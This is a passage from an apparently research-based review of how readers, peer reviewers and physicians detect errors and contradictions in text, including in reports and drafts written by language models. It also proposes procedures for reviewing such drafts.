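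Meyer and colleagues also found that the original benefit came almost entirely from one problem, about machines that make widgets, which 16 of 20 students solved in the hard font and 4 of 20 in the normal font. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it. The students with the normal font seem to have done unusually badly on that problem by chance. If they had solved it as often as other Princeton students, the original p value would have been 0.36.

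The hard font didn't raise scores on the maths problems even among people able to solve them. Meyer and colleagues looked separately at 2,145 people who solved all three problems once they had learned that the tempting answers were wrong. Before that hint, these people had averaged 2.45 with the hard font and 2.46 with the normal one. This weakens one possible defence of the font effect, which is that doubting a wrong answer to a maths problem doesn't help someone who can't work out the right one, whereas most people know that the Ark was Noah's. People spent slightly longer on the test in a hard font (about 53 seconds instead of 50), which may just be the time it takes to read it.

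Results for other tasks are little better. One attempt to repeat a font effect on logical syllogisms succeeded and four failed. An effect on football bets replicated, but it was tiny and disappeared when the researchers rephrased the question. *Disfluent fonts do not help people to solve math and non-math problems* (Sirota, Theodoropoulou and Juanchich, 2020) found no benefit outside maths either. Hard fonts have done better in experiments on memory, where several groups found a benefit and fewer found none. Meyer and colleagues suggest that reading words more slowly helps people remember them but doesn't help them reason. The results from the slowed recordings described earlier fit this explanation, because listeners remembered more of the false facts without checking them any better.

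The original font experiment is therefore weak evidence. It gave 92 participants one distorted question each, and a related finding about reasoning disappeared in much larger samples. A hard-to-read font may still have a small effect on distorted questions, but a reviewer would have little reason to print documents in one.

### Statements that seem truer the second time

Familiarity has a more reliable effect than print, but it affects a different judgement, whether a statement is true. In a typical experiment, people rate how interesting they find some true and false statements. Later they judge the truth of the same statements mixed with new ones, and they call more of the repeated ones true. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and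 found that the more often people saw a statement, the truer they judged it.

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made statements seem truer, both when people could be expected to know the facts (for example, that the Atlantic is not the largest ocean) and when they couldn't. Psychologists had long assumed that knowledge protects people from this effect.

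To find out how this happens, Fazio and colleagues compared two models. Each has three probabilities: K, that a person retrieves the relevant knowledge; F, that the person calls a statement true because it feels fluent; and G, that a person with nothing else to go on guesses "true". If people consult their knowledge first, the probability that they call a false statement true is

(1 − K) × [F + (1 − F) × G]

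If they go by fluency first, it is

F + (1 − F) × (1 − K) × G

In the first model, people rely on fluency only when their knowledge doesn't give them an answer, while in the second, fluency can keep them from consulting their knowledge. The table shows the difference using invented values, where K is 0.6, G is 0.5, and repetition raises F from 0.1 to 0.3.

| Statements called true | New | Repeated |
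|---|---|---|
| True statements, either model | 82% | 86% |
| False statements, knowledge first | 22% | 26% |
| False statements, fluency first | 28% | 44% |

If people consult their knowledge before relying on fluency, repetition raises the share of statements they judge true by four percentage points, for true and false statements alike. They say "true" more often but tell truth from falsehood as well as before. If people rely on fluency first, repetition raises that share much more for false statements than for true ones, so they get worse at telling them apart. Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better.

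Newer work has reopened the question. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) revises the knowledge-first model to allow that refuting a false statement may be harder than confirming a true one. A false statement resembles the relevant memory less closely than a true one does, and the reader also has to work out that the statement and the memory conflict. With this change, the knowledge-first model did about as well as its rival on seven earlier sets of data and better in two new experiments with 324 people. However, three experiments in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) favour a loss of discrimination, although they cannot rule out a mere shift in bias if knowledge differs between true and false statements.

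Whichever model is right, these experiments measure belief in a statement, not the ability to spot an error. The experimenter presents one claim at a time and asks whether it is true. Participants don't have to pick the doubtful claim out of a page of sound ones, or realise without prompting that there is anything to judge. Someone might find the claim about the Atlantic a little more plausible after a second reading and still object to it in a report. *Illusory implications* explains that one group of theories attributes the ratings to the feeling of ease and not to any real change in belief.

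Spotting errors may affect what people believe afterwards. The Psychologist describes experiments in which people judged a statement's accuracy when they first read it, and repeating the statement later then did less to make them believe it. This worked only if they had the relevant knowledge, such as which planet is closest to the sun, and not for obscure claims, such as that Garfield was the twenty-first US president. A reader who misses an error in a report's summary may therefore find it more believable when it is repeated in the conclusion.

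### Smooth prose

We can't infer the effect of smooth prose from the effects of print and repetition. Song and Schwarz changed the font but kept the words the same. They expected other sources of fluency, such as visual contrast, background noise and length of exposure, to have the same effect, but they didn't test any of these or mention how well a text is organised. Even if the font effect is real, it wouldn't make readers treat a polished report differently from a clumsy one, because both normally appear in equally clear type.

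A study by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, which Song and Schwarz cite, comes closer because it changed the wording. People were more likely to accept a saying as true when it rhymed ("woes unite foes") than when it made the same point without a rhyme. But this study also measured belief, and a rhyme is very different from a well-organised page. Marsh and Fazio varied the difficulty of whole stories, but they compared the false facts readers gave on a later test, not the errors readers noticed while reading.

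Easy reading could either hide errors or expose them. If Glenberg and his colleagues are right that readers assume they understand until something goes wrong, smooth prose should give them little reason to doubt that assumption. It also gives readers more ways to connect a false sentence to the rest of the text. But readers must understand two statements to notice that they conflict, and clear writing makes both easier to understand. In a badly organised report, a reader may never realise that two figures forty lines apart describe the same budget.

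Claims that fluent machine-written text hides its errors assume that easy reading makes errors harder to notice, and direct evidence for that link is missing. A direct test would put the same wrong sentence into two versions of a passage, one well organised and the other with its connectives removed and some of its sentences out of order. It would also need error-free passages in both styles, because readers may object to clumsy writing whether or not it contains a mistake. Without them, researchers couldn't tell whether smooth prose had made readers worse at telling wrong sentences from correct ones or only less suspicious overall.

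## Expert reviewers and manuscripts with planted errors

Most of the readers in these experiments were students or volunteers with little reason to care about the text, but a peer reviewer's job is to find faults. Before a scientific journal publishes a study, its editor usually sends the manuscript to two or more specialists, who report its weaknesses and recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. Several medical journals have tested their reviewers with manuscripts that contained deliberate errors, and the reviewers reported about a third of the major ones at best.

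### Three experiments at medical journals

*Annals of Emergency Medicine* tested 203 reviewers with an invented manuscript claiming that the drug propranolol relieved migraine (Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues, *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, 1998; described in KevinMD, 2013). The manuscript contained ten major and 13 minor errors. The 117 reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors, the 67 who wanted a revision found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. Across the three groups, reviewers found an average of about 3.4 of the ten major errors.

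The *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) ran the other two experiments. In *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998), Godlee, Gale and Martyn took a paper the journal had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who responded mentioned two of these weaknesses on average.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, describe a larger experiment with 607 reviewers. The researchers took three published reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives which treatment, disguised them, and inserted nine major and five minor errors into each. The reviewers knew that the papers were part of a study. Some dropped out, and according to *Keep calm and carry on*, between 418 and 522 people reviewed each paper.

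| Experiment | Major errors planted | Average number found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 10 | 3.4 | 34% |
| Godlee and colleagues (all eight weaknesses) | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, second paper | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, third paper | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

If each reviewer independently finds 29% of the major errors, two reviewers will both miss about half of them (0.71 × 0.71). The true share is probably higher, because some errors are harder to find than others and both reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

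The BMJ reviewers also differed from one another more than chance would explain. If all of them had been equally likely to report any given error, the standard deviation of the number found in the first paper would have been at most about 1.4, but it was 1.9. Baker and Anderson found no sign of stable differences between readers, though they had only three passages per person. The BMJ reviewers may have differed in skill, in effort, or in how many faults they bothered to write down.

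### Errors of method and contradictions

Many of the planted errors were flaws in method, which need not contradict anything else in the manuscript. For example, a report might say that doctors chose which patients would receive the new treatment. That sentence may be accurate and consistent with the rest of the report, so a reviewer needs to know how trials should be run to recognize the flaw. The averages in the table therefore do not measure how often reviewers detect internal inconsistencies.

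In all three BMJ papers, the error reviewers caught most often was a biased method of randomisation. More than 60% of reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of other reviewers. Reviewers were particularly poor at noticing errors about the context of the study.

One of Baxt's errors was close to a contradiction. The manuscript's conclusions did not follow from its results, though weak results can fail to support a claim without being incompatible with it. 68% of the reviewers missed this error. The 32% who noticed it are close to the average for all the major errors, so this mismatch between two parts of the same text was no easier to find than the rest.

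Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, studied strict contradictions, which they define as statements or results that cannot both be true. They used a published report of a heart treatment rather than planting errors. The report had gone through peer review and, after complaints, a second round of statistical review. Long analysis had found 37 discrepancies in it, and participants found two more.

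In one table, 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a certain condition, which would be 36.2 people. In another, a measurement falls from 1,546 to 1,539, but the change is listed as −29.3 instead of −7. Some patients are listed as attending a check-up after they had died or dropped out of contact.

The researchers asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures. On average, participants missed 95.3% of them, and 62% found none. 82% missed even the discrepancy that people noticed most often. Nobody noticed that the figures implied a patient with a heart failure class of −24.8, on a scale that runs from 1 to 4.

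Cole and colleagues scored participants generously. Anyone who pointed out several examples of one type of discrepancy in a table got credit for every discrepancy of that type in that table. The researchers also left out most cases in which the report had not marked a significant result, because these didn't clearly fit the definition they had given participants.

These results are much worse than Glenberg's students achieved with neighbouring sentences, even though both groups knew they were looking for contradictions. Part of the reason must be that many discrepancies appear only after a calculation. A reader can understand both "18.1%" and "200 patients" correctly and see nothing wrong until they multiply them. The children Markman tested had the same difficulty with contradictions that they had to infer.

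Many participants also didn't do what the researchers had asked. When questioned afterwards, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables. Others had compared the two groups of patients or tried to work out what the trial had found, which is how people normally read a table. Inexperience and lack of time don't explain much of the failure. Half of the participants were medical students, and those who recorded their time typically spent about 20 minutes, but people who had published research and spent at least that long still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

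### Training, blinding and signing

Godlee and her colleagues tested whether reviewers would do better if they were blinded to the authors' names or had to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference, and the average number of weaknesses reported was between 1.7 and 2.1 in every group. Blinding may have made reviewers less likely to recommend rejection. Their odds of doing so were about half those of reviewers who knew the authors' names, although the confidence interval (0.3 to 1.0) extends to 1.0, which would mean no effect.

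The BMJ reviewers in the larger experiment took part in a trial of training, which Schroter, Black and colleagues reported in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomised trial. A second group received similar material to work through at home, and a control group had no training. The second paper arrived two to three months later and the third about six months after that.

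| Group | Major errors found, second paper | Major errors found, third paper |
|---|---|---|
| Taught themselves | 3.14 | 3.37 |
| Attended the workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 |

On the second paper, trained reviewers found about one more of the nine errors than untrained reviewers did. Schroter and her colleagues call the effect slight, and by the third paper the difference was no longer significant after they adjusted for scores on the first paper and for multiple comparisons. The gap narrowed because the untrained group found more errors in the third paper than in the second, while the trained group did no worse. The third paper may have been easier, and weaker reviewers were also more likely to drop out. Those who reviewed only the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed.

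Training may also have made reviewers more willing to find fault. In the self-taught group, 92% recommended rejecting the second paper, compared with 84% of those who attended the workshop and 76% of the control group. The papers were poor enough to deserve rejection, so Schroter and colleagues could reasonably count this as an improvement. But they counted only the planted errors that reviewers reported, not mistaken criticisms of sound passages, so we can't tell how much of the extra error trained reviewers reported in the second paper came from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to criticize.

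Reviews of the research have found that training peer reviewers has small benefits. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four trials and found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports, though results varied considerably between trials. The findings are compatible because quality scores also measure how constructive reviewers are and how well they support their comments.

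Studies agree less about the effect of long experience. KevinMD describes a 2007 study of 2,856 reviews by 308 people, in which neither academic rank nor formal training in statistics predicted how highly the journal rated a review. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with extended training in statistics and epidemiology wrote better reviews. Both studies concern the overall quality of reviews, so neither contradicts the finding that graduate students catch more errors in their own field.

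### Errors that reviewers noticed and left out

In all three experiments, the researchers judged reviewers by what they wrote, but busy specialists may have noticed more errors than they reported. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she was a reviewer in a BMJ experiment with eight planted errors, apparently the one by Godlee and her colleagues. She told the editors that the paper had several fatal flaws, listed three, and offered to provide more, but they never asked. She is sure that many other reviewers also wrote just enough to get the paper rejected and went back to work.

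Schroter and her colleagues accept that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject a paper. Yet in both Baxt's experiment and theirs, reviewers who recommended rejection reported more errors than the others. This doesn't show that they reported everything they noticed, because finding a serious error is also a reason to reject. A reviewer might find six errors, decide on rejection and write down three. Since most of the BMJ reviewers recommended rejection, the average number of errors reported may well understate how many they noticed.

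Reviewers who didn't reject the paper are a better test, because someone who wants a manuscript revised has good reason to list what needs to change. In Baxt's experiment, reviewers who asked for a revision reported only 30% of the major errors. At the BMJ, fewer than 40% of the reviewers who didn't reject the paper mentioned the biased randomisation. Some may have noticed it and thought it unimportant, but that would also be a failure of review, because this flaw can undermine an entire trial.

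Greenhalgh's own review makes the low average harder to explain. If the three fatal flaws she found were among the planted ones, she reported more than the typical reviewer, even though she deliberately stopped early. Many others must have stopped even sooner or noticed very little.

Cole's experiment largely avoids the problem because participants only had to list discrepancies. They didn't have to give a verdict, and there were no authors they might want to spare from criticism. They may have grown bored after the first few discrepancies, but boredom can't explain why 62% didn't list even one that counted.

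A reviewer's opinion of the findings also affects how many errors they report. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises an experiment by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals assessed a report of a trial. Some received a version in which the treatment worked, and others received an otherwise identical version in which it made no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the version without a positive result and gave its methods a lower score. Those who liked the result may have searched less hard, or they may have noticed the same errors and excused them.

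Greenhalgh complains more broadly that these experiments treat reviewing as spotting errors, when its real purpose is interpretation and judgement. Some of Baker's students defended themselves similarly, saying they had been reading for the main ideas. The complaint is fair as a point about the general worth of peer review. It is weaker for the error in Baxt's manuscript that matters most here, because deciding whether a conclusion follows from the results requires interpretation and judgement.

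### Planted and natural errors

Planting errors in a manuscript causes some of the same problems as planting them in laboratory texts, and the BMJ researchers met a few new ones. Their test papers had more faults than reviewers would normally see. Some reviewers searched for related work, found the original article and realised that the test paper was based on it. A few of them assumed that a published study must be good, while others saw that someone had tampered with the test paper and looked harder.

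Natural contradictions are usually less concentrated. *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports* compared 50 retracted reports with 50 unretracted ones and found a median of four discrepancies in the retracted reports and zero in the others. The report that Cole used, with 39, is therefore an extreme case.

Planting many errors in a manuscript could bias the results in either direction. People catch a larger share of distorted questions when such questions are common, so reviewers of an ordinary paper with one contradiction might be less suspicious and more likely to miss it. But reviewers of a manuscript with many errors might stop after finding three, which would lower the share they catch.

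Studies of real manuscripts give little reason to think that tests with planted errors underestimate reviewers. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of randomised trials in which peer reviewers identified a fifth of the deficiencies in reporting. That is below all the averages for planted errors, but many of the deficiencies were probably missing details, which are harder to notice than wrong statements.

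## What the experiments predict for machine-written documents

Reviewing a report written by a language model is much like peer review. The experiments described so far offer some evidence about which errors a reviewer will miss, although most used short texts written by people. Readers also catch a smaller share of errors when there are fewer to find.

### How often machine-written drafts contain errors

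*TVIR* (Ma, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine deep research systems, which search the web and then write a report with references. Each system wrote reports on 100 subjects, and another language model, GPT-5.2, counted the contradictions within each report. A report scored 100 if it had no contradictions, 90 if it had one or two, 80 if it had three or four, and so on. The systems' average scores ranged from 76 to 92, which implies roughly one to five contradictions per report. The researchers found that GPT-5.2's overall scores for the reports agreed well with people's, but it may still have missed some contradictions or counted some that weren't real.

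Contradictions seem to be rarer in fiction. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Stories*, had language models write up to 2,000 stories each and used an automatic checker to look for contradictions. It found an average of 0.09 per story for GPT-5 and 0.37 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in stories of about 9,000 words. These rates are rough. In a test on 200 other stories with 1,000 planted errors, the checker found 55% of the errors and also flagged 72 passages that matched none of them. That is 0.36 unmatched flags per story, close to the total of 0.37 per story for Claude. Some of the unmatched flags may have been real, unplanted errors, but if most were false alarms, the checker may have overestimated how often the better models contradict themselves.

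Longer texts contain more contradictions, so short samples can make a model look more consistent than it is. In *When Stories Evolve* (2026), frontier models wrote stories in 20 steps. In 56% of the stories with a contradiction, the first one appeared after step 10, so someone who read only the first half would have found none.

Conflicts with outside facts appear to be more common. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) checked the factual statements in reports by nine deep research systems, which averaged between 25 and 87 statements per report. OpenAI's reports averaged about 2.7 wrong statements out of 46 (6%), and Perplexity's about 9.1 out of 61 (15%). The check could neither confirm nor refute another 8 statements per report for OpenAI and 16 for Perplexity. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026), between 55% and 75% of the conclusions written by three deep research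 systems contained at least one fact that contradicted Cochrane's reviews of the evidence. Some of these contradictions may not be errors, since a system may have relied on good evidence that a review did not include.

Most of these figures come from models released in 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. If they do, documents will contain fewer errors, but reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of them.

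### Which errors a reviewer should miss

Reviewers should miss more contradictions when the two statements are far apart, though this is a guess. Glenberg's students found fewer contradictions when the text was longer, but the conflicting sentences were next to each other in both versions, so the result directly supports only an effect of document length. Distance should still matter, because a reader can't notice a conflict unless the earlier statement comes back to mind. In the stories that Li and colleagues examined, the average distance between conflicting statements was 23% to 31% of the story for six of the seven kinds of contradiction. In a 9,000-word story, that is 2,100 to 2,800 words, compared with an average of 69 words in the reading-time experiments with the card game and similar stories.

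A small study of loan applications fits the guess. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to change the names and identifying numbers in real financial documents, which left some of the numbers inconsistent. Three experienced loan reviewers each received a set of more than 40 files and did not know they had been altered. They reported a problem caused by the changes in 9 of the 23 files that contradicted themselves, but in only 5 of the 78 whose only contradiction was with another file in the set. The study had few reviewers, and the two groups contained different types of document, so the distance between contradictory statements may not be the main cause of the difference.

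Readers were more likely to miss a wrong term closely related to the right one in both the Moses experiments and Cook's connected passages, so the same should be true in machine-written documents. This matters most if language models tend to make such errors. That is plausible, because a model writes by choosing among likely next words and a wrong choice will often suit its context, but it is unproven. Li and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when a model gives several possible next words similar probabilities. In the two models they tested, it was 12% and 19% higher in passages with errors than in the stories as a whole. The models were less certain of their next word where they made mistakes, but entropy doesn't show whether the alternatives were related in meaning.

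Reviewers are likely to miss errors in background information more often than errors in the main point of a sentence. If a draft says, "The programme, which began in 2019, has trained 4,000 nurses," a reviewer who knows that it began in 2016 may think about the number of nurses and miss the wrong year. This prediction directly extends Baker and Wagner's finding that students caught fewer false statements in asides, but it covers only facts the reviewer knows. For contradictions within the draft, the prediction is a guess, because Glenberg's students did better when the wrong information referred back to something earlier.

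Reviewers should also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. This extends the finding that people caught more distorted questions when such questions were more common. The size of the effect in real documents is a guess, but the formula for the best threshold gives an idea of how large it could be. About 15% of the statements in Perplexity's reports are wrong, compared with 6% in OpenAI's, and contradictions are rarer still. The reader described earlier, who has a d′ of 1.1 and minds a missed error and a false alarm equally, should catch about 15% of the errors when 15% of statements are wrong, but less than 3% when 6% are wrong.

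Reviewers' confidence should be a poor guide to what they have missed. This directly extends Glenberg's results, in which students who had missed a contradiction often claimed to understand the text well. Doubts about a particular statement may be more informative, because people in Beucler's experiments were somewhat less confident than usual when they answered distorted questions wrongly. But a reviewer normally gives one verdict on a whole document, which reveals little about any single statement.

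A sixth prediction, that smooth prose hides errors, is much weaker than the others. The experiments on easy reading mostly varied print or familiarity, the font effect has not replicated reliably, and clear writing could help readers notice a contradiction by making both statements easier to understand. The other predictions would apply equally to a clumsy draft of the same length.

### Too many pairs to compare

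The number of possible contradictions grows much faster than the length of a document. A report with 400 factual statements, for example, has 400 × 399 ÷ 2, or 79,800, pairs that could conflict. Comparing them all at five seconds per pair would take 111 hours, so nobody does it. Checking every pair is slow even in shorter reports. The 46 statements in an average OpenAI report make 1,035 pairs, which would take about an hour and a half, and the 87 in the longest reports that *DeepResearchEval* checked make 3,741, which would take about five hours.

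Even comparing every pair of statements would miss some contradictions. A draft may give a total budget of ten million euros, with six million for staff and five million for buildings. Any two of these figures are compatible, but the three can't all be true. A report with 400 statements has more than ten million groups of three to check.

Readers compare only the statements that happen to come to mind. This saves them nearly all the work of checking but leaves most possible conflicts unchecked.

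Sorting the statements by topic first leaves fewer pairs to compare. If the 400 statements fall into 40 topics with ten in each, every topic has 45 pairs, for a total of 1,800. At five seconds per pair, checking them takes two and a half hours. The reviewer will still miss any contradiction between statements in different topics, so the choice of topics matters.

### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer helps more when the two people miss different errors. The next table illustrates this with ten contradictions and reviewers who work independently. In the first row, each reviewer has a 50% chance of catching each contradiction. In the second, each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching each of five easy ones and a 10% chance of catching each of five hard ones.

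| Contradictions in the draft | Left after one reviewer | Left after two | Left after three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of equal difficulty | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Five easy and five hard | 5.0 | 4.1 | 3.65 |

One reviewer catches five on average in both cases, so testing reviewers individually wouldn't reveal the difference. But a second reviewer finds another 2.5 contradictions on average in the first case and only 0.9 in the second, because the first reviewer has already caught most of the easy ones and the second is just as likely to miss the hard ones. In general, the share of errors that two such reviewers both miss is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rates across errors. Here that is 0.25 + 0 in the first row and 0.25 + 0.16 in the second.

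The predictions above imply that some real errors are harder to find than others. A contradiction between distant asides will be hard for nearly everyone. It may therefore be better to give the second reviewer a different method than to have both read the draft from beginning to end. Suppose the second reviewer's method catches 90% of the errors that were hard for the first and 10% of those that were easy. On average, the second reviewer would also find five of the ten errors alone, but the two together would miss only 0.9.

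Low detection rates limit the benefit too. Li and colleagues paid two professional web novelists to look for the 1,000 errors planted in the study's test stories. The paper reports 171 detections in the text and an average of 138.5 in a table, which would be consistent with one novelist finding 171 and the other 106. In that case, the two together would have missed 723 errors even if they never found the same one.

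A language model could serve as the second reviewer if a person checks its suggestions. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) rechecked 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their source. They prompted a model to list possible errors, preferring too many to too few, and then decided which were real. They found errors in 128 of the summaries. Models were less reliable when they had to locate the errors without help. The best of the four tested had an F1 score of 0.67, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real.

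### Procedures for review

The findings support turning statements into direct questions. Singer's experiments suggest that people can answer such questions about a fact even when they overlook a conflict with it while judging a story. A reviewer who reads "after the pilot closed in March" could write down "When did the pilot close?" and look for every passage that answers it. The question gives the reviewer a reason to go back to the earlier text. If it also makes the reviewer readier to object, that does little harm, because the reviewer can look up the answer first.

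The questions have to include facts that nobody doubts, because questions about only the suspicious passages will leave out the errors that nobody noticed. For a long document, it may be more practical to ask about every date, name and amount in the sections where a mistake would do the most harm.

The reviewer can list every figure the draft gives for the same quantity, with its page number. *AlphaEval* (2026), which tested AI agents on professional tasks, describes investment reports that give the size of a market as $50 billion in the summary and $80 billion in the analysis. Each paragraph is plausible by itself, but a list puts the two figures side by side, so the reviewer doesn't have to remember one while reading the other. The same reports sometimes predicted that a company would win more of a market than it was able to serve, so the list should also include figures that limit one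 another. The reviewer is then more likely to catch conflicts like the one over the budget, where no quantity is given two different figures.

Names and technical terms need a different check, because the wrong one may appear consistently throughout the draft. Kamas and her colleagues found that people accepted fewer distorted questions after answering a question that brought out a difference between the right and wrong terms. Before reading a report on a merger, a reviewer could write down which company is the buyer, which is the seller, and one fact true of only one of them. Checking the names against a source would also help, because the experiment used facts that people already knew, and many reviewers will not know the companies.

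A reviewer may pay more attention to an aside after copying it out as a separate sentence. "The programme began in 2019" is easier to question than the same claim between two commas. The gain is probably modest, because Baker and Wagner's students caught only somewhat fewer errors in asides than in main clauses. Separating the claims also won't ensure that reviewers use what they know, since readers who judged a story sentence by sentence still missed most of its errors.

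An organisation could also plant a few known errors in a draft before sending it for review. This would raise the proportion of errors, which might make reviewers more watchful, and it would show roughly how many errors they miss. But reviewers might stop once they had found the planted errors, and someone would have to remove them all afterwards. The planted errors would also have to be as hard to notice as the real ones, or the test would overestimate how many real errors reviewers catch.

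The findings give little support to a general warning that the draft may contain mistakes. Such a warning didn't help Baker and Anderson's students, and it didn't stop readers of fiction from picking up false facts. Reviewers of machine-written text have usually heard the warning already, and it doesn't identify which of 79,800 pairs to compare. Extra pay hardly improved students' ability to reject distorted questions, so it isn't promising either.

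More time is unlikely to help much if the reviewer uses it only to read more slowly. Slower recordings and red print both led people to repeat more of a story's false facts later. A reviewer shown a highlighted figure still needs a question to answer about it, such as whether the table on page 12 gives the same amount.

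## Tests with machine-written text

Few experiments have measured how well people find errors in text that a language model wrote. The one most like the laboratory studies of contradictions is Flores Cruz's doctoral dissertation, *Detecting Error in AI-Generated Text* (2026), which used the error-detection paradigm with AI-generated expository passages. Some readers looked for internal inconsistencies and others for external ones.

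### Author labels and reading speed

In the first experiment, Flores Cruz told some readers that a person had written the passages, told others that an AI had, and did not tell a third group who wrote them. The label made no significant difference to hit rate, sensitivity or response bias.

People who distrust AI should object more readily to a passage labeled as AI-written, but they didn't. This suggests that the label doesn't make readers more careful, just as a general warning made no difference to Baker and Anderson's students. But some people may trust a machine's facts more than a stranger's while others trust them less, and these reactions would cancel out in an average. In the stories where a speaker's credibility did affect readers, it was much clearer whether to trust the speaker.

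An AI wrote all the passages, including those labeled as human-written, so the experiment tests the effect of readers' beliefs about the author. Without human-written passages, it can't show whether errors are harder to notice in machine-written prose. It also doesn't test the predictions about distance, related terms, asides and rare errors.

Reading comprehension and working memory predicted how well people detected errors. This would suggest lasting differences between readers, which Baker and Anderson looked for but didn't find. The result needs to be replicated because these analyses were exploratory.

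The second experiment varied how fast the words appeared, which chatbot designers can control. Readers saw 100, 300 or 600 words a minute. The slowest group had a significantly higher hit rate than the fastest and was more willing to flag passages. Sensitivity and attitudes towards AI didn't differ significantly.

Readers shown the text more slowly found more of the errors, and Flores Cruz concludes that slower presentation improved detection. But these readers don't seem to have been better at telling faulty passages from sound ones. They were more willing to object, so they probably flagged more sound passages too. If the fast readers had objected as freely, they might have found just as many errors without extra reading time.

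A non-significant difference in sensitivity doesn't prove that sensitivity was the same. Sensitivity depends on both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, so it is harder to estimate precisely than the hit rate alone. It would be surprising if people understood text as well at ten words a second as at fewer than two. Flores Cruz takes the results as evidence that fast presentation impairs comprehension. But poorer comprehension should have reduced sensitivity, and the experiment gives no good evidence that it did.

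The experiment's results mostly support the expectation that extra time alone does little for a reviewer. Readers can catch more errors by slowing down, but they also raise more false alarms. Again, the experiment included no human-written text for comparison.

### Physicians who edit drafted replies

Reviewers at work usually have to do more with a text than judge it. In a 2025 simulation, Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary-care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages before "sending" them. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a medicine's name, another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and a third didn't address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth responded to a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as if it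 were a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unedited. At least four physicians per draft must therefore have changed something else in the message and left the error in place, so evidently an edited text hasn't always been checked for errors.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. That physician wasn't necessarily more skilled than the rest. If all 20 had a one-in-three chance of catching each error, there would still be a 22% chance that at least one would catch all four. The 66.6% average doesn't quite match Medical Economics' report that only five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis error. If the other 15 missed it and at least 13 missed each of the other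 errors, the average must be at least 67.5%.

Primary-care physicians presumably know the signs of ketoacidosis, so most of those who missed that error probably failed to use what they knew. Ignorance more plausibly explains why physicians missed the error in the vaccination advice, because that advice changes often.

The study is also relevant to the prediction that confidence is a poor guide to missed errors. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. But these questions were about the drafts in general, and 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. Asking the physicians how sure they were about each draft would have been a better test.

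Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts contained no errors. This fits the prediction about rare errors but doesn't test it, because every physician saw the same proportion of faulty drafts. The study also included no drafts written by people, so physicians might miss just as many errors in a reply drafted by a nurse.

Radiologists did much better in a study where errors were common. By the published counts in *RadMatch* (2026), fewer than one report in ten had no planted errors. Four radiologists logged an average of 1.3 errors in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. They logged only three errors in 32 readings of reports without planted errors. These totals can include errors that nobody planted, so they aren't hit rates. The radiologists' task was also to record errors,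 while the physicians were answering patients, so we can't attribute the difference to how common the errors were.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) varied how common a language model expected errors to be when it reviewed drafts. The model checked each draft against company accounts, looking up one line at a time. In 40 pairs of drafts with a true error rate of 30%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups when told that the rate was 3%. Fewer lookups probably lead to more misses, since in another of the study's experiments the model caught 32% of faulty drafts with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. The result supports the prediction that this model misses more errors when it expects fewer, but it is not direct evidence about people, who usually learn from experience how rare errors are.

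The physicians' results may not carry over to ordinary practice. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 healthcare professionals in New York, who used only 19.4% of the available drafts. People who can ignore a draft and write their own reply may send fewer of the machine's errors than the physicians in the simulation did. But they probably use the drafts that look finished, and those can still contain a wrong diagnosis.

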